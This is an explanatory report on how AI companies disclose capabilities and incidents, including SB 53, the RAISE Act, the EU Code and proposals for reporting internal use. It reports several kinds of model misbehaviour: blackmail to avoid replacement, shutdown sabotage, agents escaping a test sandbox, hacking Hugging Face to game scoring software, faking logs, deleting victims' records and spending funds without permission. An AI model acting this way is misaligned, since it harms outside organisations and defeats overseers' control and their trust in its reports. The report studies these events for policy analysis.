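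A proof also leaves out most of what a user or regulator would want to know, such as how often the model fails at everyday work or ignores its instructions. In August, while OpenAI was still testing Astra internally, people online were treating a few impressive results as evidence that a new era had begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accepted that the model was amazing but called this reasoning the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. After the model's release, Marcus (2026) added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts had been given an early look and sceptics had not. A company that picks both the results and the first reviewers can give a false impression even if every number it publishes is accurate.

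Checking a proof in Lean does not show what the model that produced it was trained on. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. According to his statement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, staff told him that the model had not looked up user data, and when he asked again about training he got no answer. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the two released it. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly, which is evidence against copying, but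 only OpenAI can examine the training data.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Companies choose which results to announce, and employees sometimes want the public to hear about other things. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

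According to these sources, both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future top models inside the companies permanently. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit ahead of safety.

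In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to allow more work on security. As Mills quotes them, the replies neither confirm nor deny that staff are having this argument.

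Anonymous sources can establish more than sceptics sometimes allow, because the reporter knows who they are, can check where they work, and can compare their accounts. With more than two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one or two resentful employees invented the dispute. Some people can describe their work only anonymously. Named insiders had also already voiced similar worries, including Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

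The word "many" is harder to support. Mills spoke to 25 people inside and outside the two companies, but the article does not break them down by employer or job. That many people could be most of a specialist safety team or a tiny share of a company's staff. Worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and if several sources attended the same meeting, their accounts are not fully independent. An anonymous survey of all staff, published with the number who replied, would be a much better guide to how common the worry is.

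The proofs already give outsiders some evidence for the factual claim that the unreleased models are far stronger than the public ones. Any prediction about whether someone can make such models safe enough to release is a judgement about research that has not happened yet, and more sources would not make it correct.

### Arguments for and against keeping models internal

The risk of misuse is the best reason to hold a model back, at least where attackers can act faster than defenders can make repairs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws, 99% of which were still unfixed when it announced the model. Axios reported in June that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. In those conditions, giving software makers a head start protects even people who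 have never heard of the model. The case for holding a model back weakens as software makers fix the flaws and other companies build models with similar skills.

Companies also want to stop others from copying their models. A rival can collect a strong model's answers and use them to train a cheaper one, a method called distillation. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, including those that look like distillation. Keeping outsiders from using a model at all makes distillation harder. This helps the company's profits, but it also helps keep dangerous abilities away from firms that might add no safeguards.

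News of a result can set off a race even when the model stays private. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI started its mathematics effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he said. If a rumour can lead a competitor to spend millions of dollars within a week, a company has a commercial reason to say nothing. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might also prefer fewer such announcements.

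Withholding models, however, leaves a handful of people in charge of the best systems. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves, mostly large technology companies and others responsible for widely used software. A smaller firm might have had just as much to fear from an attack. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Axios asked what happens to scientists when the company that sells them research tools can also compete with them using vastly greater resources. A company that uses its strongest model for AI research may extend its lead.

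Withholding a model also keeps the best evidence about its risks inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, according to Anthropic's documents, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the model had passed the 24-hour review and staff were using it. A model can therefore pose risks without being released, as an Anthropic spokesperson conceded in November. Only the company can see those risks at first hand, which is why some researchers want rules on what it must report about internal use. Anthropic did publish an account of the problems with Mythos Preview, but it decided what to include.

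Most reasons for withholding a model are reasons to restrict access to it, and a company can do that without keeping the model secret. Anthropic published 244 pages about a model it would not sell, and OpenAI described one that was still in training, both without giving attackers a usable tool. The danger of misuse justifies hiding the details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but it is a poor reason to hide that a model exists, roughly how capable it is or whether it has caused serious incidents. Competition gives a company a stronger motive to hide those things, but that secrecy mainly benefits the company, and the public loses the chance to prepare.

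Keeping the top models internal permanently would make it harder for the public to understand what they can do. Mills describes one version in which companies would keep the models to themselves and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science and mathematics. People might still get new medicines or proofs, but independent researchers could not test the underlying models, and critics such as Marcus could not look for tasks they fail at.

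## What the law makes companies disclose

A company that keeps a powerful model to itself is no longer completely free to choose what it tells outsiders. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law. California became the first American state to do so when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

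### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. Doing that many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

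Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, has some duties under the law. Most of the important ones apply only to "large frontier developers", those of these companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A company that trains more efficiently could build a very capable model and stay below the threshold. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds it, because companies seldom publish how much computing they used. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

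### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. It explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what the company does if the model has them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

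The company must also follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is written there. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development in certain circumstances.

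The other public document is a report that every frontier developer must publish when it releases a model. It must list basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

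SB 53 requires a company to publish this report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company to use. Letting outsiders evaluate the model does not count as deployment. SB 53 therefore required no public report on Mythos Preview during the six weeks Anthropic used it internally before announcing it, even if the model was above the computing threshold.

### What only the state gets

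A large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office may show these summaries only to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

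An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the late amendments. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, still describes a summary of internal-use risks as part of the public report, so even specialists can overestimate how much information the public gets.

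Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
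- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

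Legislators said they kept incident reports and internal assessments confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That reason is much weaker once the danger has passed. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

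### Penalties and the first year

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it, one with $500 million in revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

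Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom SB 53 partly protects) and the attorney general's suspicions, because the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

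Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI itself told the public about the break-in and chose which outside investigators to let in. Those investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

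SB 53 excludes only safety tests designed to provoke the deception itself, and OpenAI was measuring skill at hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering tests like OpenAI's, and cites it as part of the explanation for the gap. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test for deception, and the case would then depend on whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

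At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders can look for the published frameworks and system cards, but they cannot find out whether a company has sent its quarterly summaries. They will also have no official count of incidents until the first annual report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in, the only enforcement step that Mission Local described in September.

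State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual audits by outside firms, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic design. AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, then checks what they say. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and they want California to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. They know the subject from inside both government and industry, since one author has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another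 to Anthropic. But in the law's first year, the state trusted companies far more than it checked what they said.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require much the same as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

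The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| Rules | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees |
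|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report at release; anonymised incident totals from 2027 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; report at release; list of registered companies | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours; details of ownership |
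| EU Code of Practice | Shortened framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework and model reports, including how the company uses the model internally; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The company therefore cannot delay its report until an internal investigation is complete. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so a faster deadline would not have helped with an event that California's officials judged to be outside that definition. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The state's first annual report, which must include anonymised incident data, is not due until 2028.

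European regulators get a fuller account of incidents than California's do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that an incident report under the Code must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. California's report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved.

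Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The direct benefit to the European public is modest, though, because the most detailed documents go to the Commission.

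### A proposal for reporting internal use

California and the EU both make companies report on internal use, but neither specifies what the reports should contain or which parts the public should see. Charnock and colleagues try to fill in those details. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can buy the same model. They reason that a model with access to the training system could sabotage its successor whether or not it is also on sale.

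They sort the questions a company should answer into four categories.

| Category | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, for example in hacking? How well do they score on tests of AI research? |
| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
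| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor the models? Has it tested whether a model can consistently fool the monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access? |

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to an extra chapter in a system card, because internal research continues between releases and some of it never leads to a particular product.

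Companies have reason to resist disclosure, because describing how they use models in training could reveal methods that rivals would copy. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public version can stay general, while auditors and regulators get the details. A company could also delay publication so that regulators learn about a new family of models before competitors do. OpenAI has already disclosed that its researchers used Codex to find faults in a training run, which suggests that companies can say something useful about internal work without revealing methods that rivals could copy.

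Security is a harder problem because an exact description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that train a model to behave well, which a company can usually publish, from the safeguards that catch misbehavior, which may need to stay confidential. Confidential review can still improve those safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

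Disclosure could also speed up the race between companies. If one revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, others might move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues propose sending such figures to regulators, or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. This would help, but rivals can also start racing in response to a rumour, as OpenAI did in mathematics, while the public knows nothing.

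Charnock and colleagues concede that they cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation, and that reports are difficult to verify. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be used against the company later. But that can happen only if someone obtains evidence that contradicts the report. Companies can also avoid an embarrassing report by investigating less thoroughly, a danger that METR has raised. SB 53 makes companies summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that carries out fewer or shallower assessments has less to report to the state.

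The most promising check so far was voluntary. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the strongest models they were using internally, and that METR published a joint risk report in May 2026.

### Would a general summary help a layperson?

Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as offering the most value for the least effort: what worrying behaviour companies watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Whether ordinary readers would learn anything from these disclosures depends on how companies write them.

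If a company reports that "most changes to our training systems receive appropriate human review", people could be reading 51% of the changes or 99%, and "review" could mean an hour's study or a glance. Suppose the company instead reports that people read 60% of the changes this quarter, down from 90% a year earlier, and that AI checked the rest. These figures are invented, but real ones like them would show anyone that the company was handing over more of the checking to its models. Readers might not know whether 60% is safe, but they could usefully ask an expert or a legislator, and the vague statement would not have prompted that question.

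A company could describe the difference between its internal and public models in equally plain words. It could say "our internal model can break into a fully updated web browser without help, and the one we sell cannot," which readers can understand with no technical knowledge and which would not help a hacker. Readers would learn almost nothing from "our internal model has improved cybersecurity capabilities," which would not help a hacker either.

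Lists of safeguards would probably be less useful to most people than test results. A layperson who reads that a company uses classifiers, probes and interaction logs will know that it has taken precautions, but not whether they work. It is easier to understand a report that outside experts tried for three weeks to get past the monitoring and succeeded several times. But test results are also easier to misread, because a company that invites hard tests will report more failures than one that runs easy ones.

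General summaries can therefore inform a layperson if they include a comparison with last year or with the models on sale. Companies have the least reason to volunteer those comparisons, since they can be embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that figures on human review may belong in private reports to regulators, because they could expose gaps in oversight. But the public would most want to hear about those gaps, and a percentage reveals few trade secrets.

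Most people will never read these reports. They will hear about them from journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can compare companies and notice when a figure disappears. That work would be much easier if every company answered the same questions in the same form each quarter, instead of choosing its own measures.

### Prospectuses and proposed laws

Securities law, which exists to protect investors, can also bring information to the public. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public, as Anthropic set out to do in 2026, must publish a prospectus that describes the important risks to its business. Anyone can read it, and investors who lose money can sue if it contained a material falsehood or was misleading because of a material omission. For a large company, such a lawsuit could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

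The risks listed in a prospectus are those that might reduce the value of the shares. A dangerous model is relevant because it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Lawyers also have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since a warning helps protect the company later. A statement that models "may behave in unexpected and harmful ways" is therefore weak evidence that staff have seen anything alarming. Passages about events that have already happened are more informative, and American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by presenting such an event as only a possibility.

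A discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is one of three major federal proposals on advanced AI from late 2026, along with the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, and none of them is law.

Another federal draft, not yet formally introduced, could reduce what states can demand. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end some of California's disclosure duties without creating equivalent ones. California's legislators, meanwhile, are moving to require more of companies. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1,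 which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, described as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

Evaluators inside a company could compare its quarterly summary with the underlying logs, ask staff about unreported incidents and test models before they went on sale. The regulator would learn a great deal from this, but how much the public learned would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

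## Telling the public about alarming behaviour

When an AI company finds that one of its models has lied, cheated or attacked something, staff have to decide whether to tell outsiders and how to describe it. In May 2025 Anthropic told the public that a model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into a real company's systems, and nine days later Anthropic admitted that its own models had done something similar. The headlines were about equally alarming, although the blackmail attempt had no real victim.

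### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one test, staff placed the model in an invented company and let it read the company's emails. According to *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), the model learned from the emails that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

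The testers wanted to know what the model would do when it had no good way to avoid replacement, so they let it choose only between accepting replacement and manipulating someone. According to the system card, it used blackmail in 84% of trials when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Anthropic also noted that the model preferred to send pleas to the people in charge when it could.

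The 84% figure comes from one scenario that the testers had built to make blackmail tempting, so it doesn't directly measure how often Claude threatens people in ordinary use. Similarly, a carmaker that drives 100 cars into a wall and breaks 84 windscreens learns how well windscreens survive a crash, but not what share of drivers will break theirs.

According to headlines, the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Both phrases have some basis in the test, but they omit that the engineer and the affair were invented. People on social media were also angry about a second test, in which the model alerted the authorities to unethical use, and some said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman defended the company's openness but thought headlines about an evil AI were of little use if they left people wondering whether their chatbot was plotting against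 them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the institute AI2, replied that the people who need this information are those who follow AI closely, whom he called "a minority in the world". That fairly describes the readers of a 120-page system card, but far more people read the headlines. A company that publishes a startling percentage can expect people to repeat it without the conditions it depends on.

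### Did openness count against Anthropic?

Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. Reporters have much more to write about when a company runs difficult tests and publishes findings such as blackmail than when it publishes nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. Critics complained about both.

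Despite the silence about rival models, tests found alarming behaviour in them too. That month Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 trials, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic ran scenarios like the blackmail test on 16 models from several companies, and models from every developer chose blackmail or another harmful act at least some of the time.

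A later catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows how strongly disclosure affects the public record. A search of public documents, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, found 24 cases of misbehaving AI agents with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from other companies. It is more likely that Anthropic writes down more of its incidents than that its agents misbehave more often.

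Anthropic's openness did bring it bad publicity, but there is less evidence that the publicity silenced anyone. The lapses at OpenAI and Google came before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines cannot have caused them. Anthropic kept publishing long, unflattering system cards, and in September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports on individual incidents.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Staff ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get, in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate problems began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Along the way, one agent took over a program belonging to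 a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins it reported on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how they happened during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected.

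The table shows who knew about these events and when. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's message of 17 July.

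| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into an outside system during a test | Apparently nobody until August |
| From April | Three more Claude models break into the systems of three organisations | Apparently nobody until July |
| Late May | OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
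| 10–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Still nobody at OpenAI knows its agents did it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
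| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations | The two organisations it can reach, neither of which had noticed |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | The public learns of the missed warnings |
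| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident and revises its explanation | Everyone |

Once the companies understood what had happened, they told the public within days, OpenAI after one and Anthropic after six. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had looked at the records or the people who had seen something did not realise it was important. A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised messages and internet access about eight weeks before the announcement, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. A disclosure rule would have made little difference here, because OpenAI had not yet pieced together the information it would have had to disclose.

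OpenAI's agents also flooded a dormant German wiki for software developers, and this time the delay in telling the public looks more like a choice. They left roughly 17,000 posts, starting on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone using OpenAI's network browsed the site on 21 June and the posts stopped the next day, so people at the company probably knew by then. The public learned of it on 4 September from outside researchers, who had reconstructed the deleted pages.

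OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had treated misbehaviour of this kind as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident that required a public notice. That distinction may well reflect how the company's departments divided the work, but it would have meant little to the moderator deleting the posts. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered such events either.

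### What the companies later corrected

OpenAI (2026) called its statement of 21 July preliminary. The statement described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released. A week later, the company explained that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that by late September the company's wider review had led it to contact dozens of affected organisations.

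News reports then confused what OpenAI had said and when. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which covers a letter from AI company employees about a week after the announcement, reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had hacked both Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's statement that day names only Hugging Face, and its August account concerns a program run by one of Modal's customers.

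The more important correction was about the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. It then asked METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The two groups identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of these agents had joined the attack. According to Forlini, the agents already had a way to produce the answers by the time of the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as honest work, and they altered records of what they had done.

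A student who steals the answers and also rewrites the invigilator's notes is harder to catch next time than one who only steals the answers, so the July account made the behaviour look less serious than it was. OpenAI added in August that its scoring software did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, so covering up the cheating did nothing for their scores.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. Its researchers later re-ran the model Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence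 was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written.

The July post also gave a reason for optimism: the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran that model, it continued in most cases, so the first result may have been chance. The September assessment also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the organisation it attacked. The July post described the data Opus 4.7 had obtained but did not mention the deletion.

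Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its early analysis. Disclosing quickly was probably the right choice, since the affected organisations needed to know. The basic fact in both July announcements, that there had been intrusions into real systems, also proved much more reliable than the explanations. A company in a hurry could publish what its models did and explain why later.

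Some news reports changed what the companies had said. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed to OpenAI a claim that its models "went rogue", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's statement. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) said that Claude models "broke out" of a test environment, although Anthropic had said that internet access was open. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), was both alarming and accurate.

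"Rogue" suggests a system that has abandoned its task for some purpose of its own. Anthropic found no sign of this in any of its incidents. The word fits OpenAI's agents a little better, because some stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in environments people had built. Those weaknesses explain how the models got out, but not why they kept going.

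### Tens of thousands of incidents

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. An incident meant any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's sources counted failed attempts to get around a restriction as well as successful ones. Some incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

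Mills took the number as a sign that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. That may be true, but a count of incidents does not measure complexity. If a company runs two million tests and one in a hundred goes wrong, it has 20,000 incidents, all of which could come from the same fault. Mills also says that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage produces a large total.

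Earlier that month Anthropic had reported searching about 481 million records and finding only four incidents as serious as its break-ins. The figures of four and tens of thousands can both be right, because the first counts attacks on real organisations and the second counts almost anything a careful reviewer would flag. The larger number is a practical worry because people cannot read that many records closely. So companies use AI to search them, and Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

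*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that lets any OpenAI employee flag a suspected case of misbehaviour. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer, so the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that affected someone outside the company. OpenAI says it may issue a short notice first.

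By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The four newest entries all dated from June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. A six-day deadline is welcome, but it starts only when somebody notices an incident, and OpenAI did not know about three of these four until August or September.

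### Five questions to ask about an alarming report

A reader without technical training can reach a fairly sensible view of alarming behaviour by asking whether it happened in a test or in real use, how often it happened, what instructions the model had, what harm resulted and what the company changed.

| Question | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
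| Test or real? | A test with invented people | A test that led to attacks on real companies | Tests that led to attacks on real organisations |
| How often? | 84% of trials in one version of the scenario | 700 agents joined the main attack | 6 of 141,006 test runs, with a seventh found later |
| What instructions? | Consider the long-term consequences; the only choices were blackmail or replacement | Solve very hard hacking problems, some perhaps impossible | Break into a fictional target; no internet access; no stated limits on where to look |
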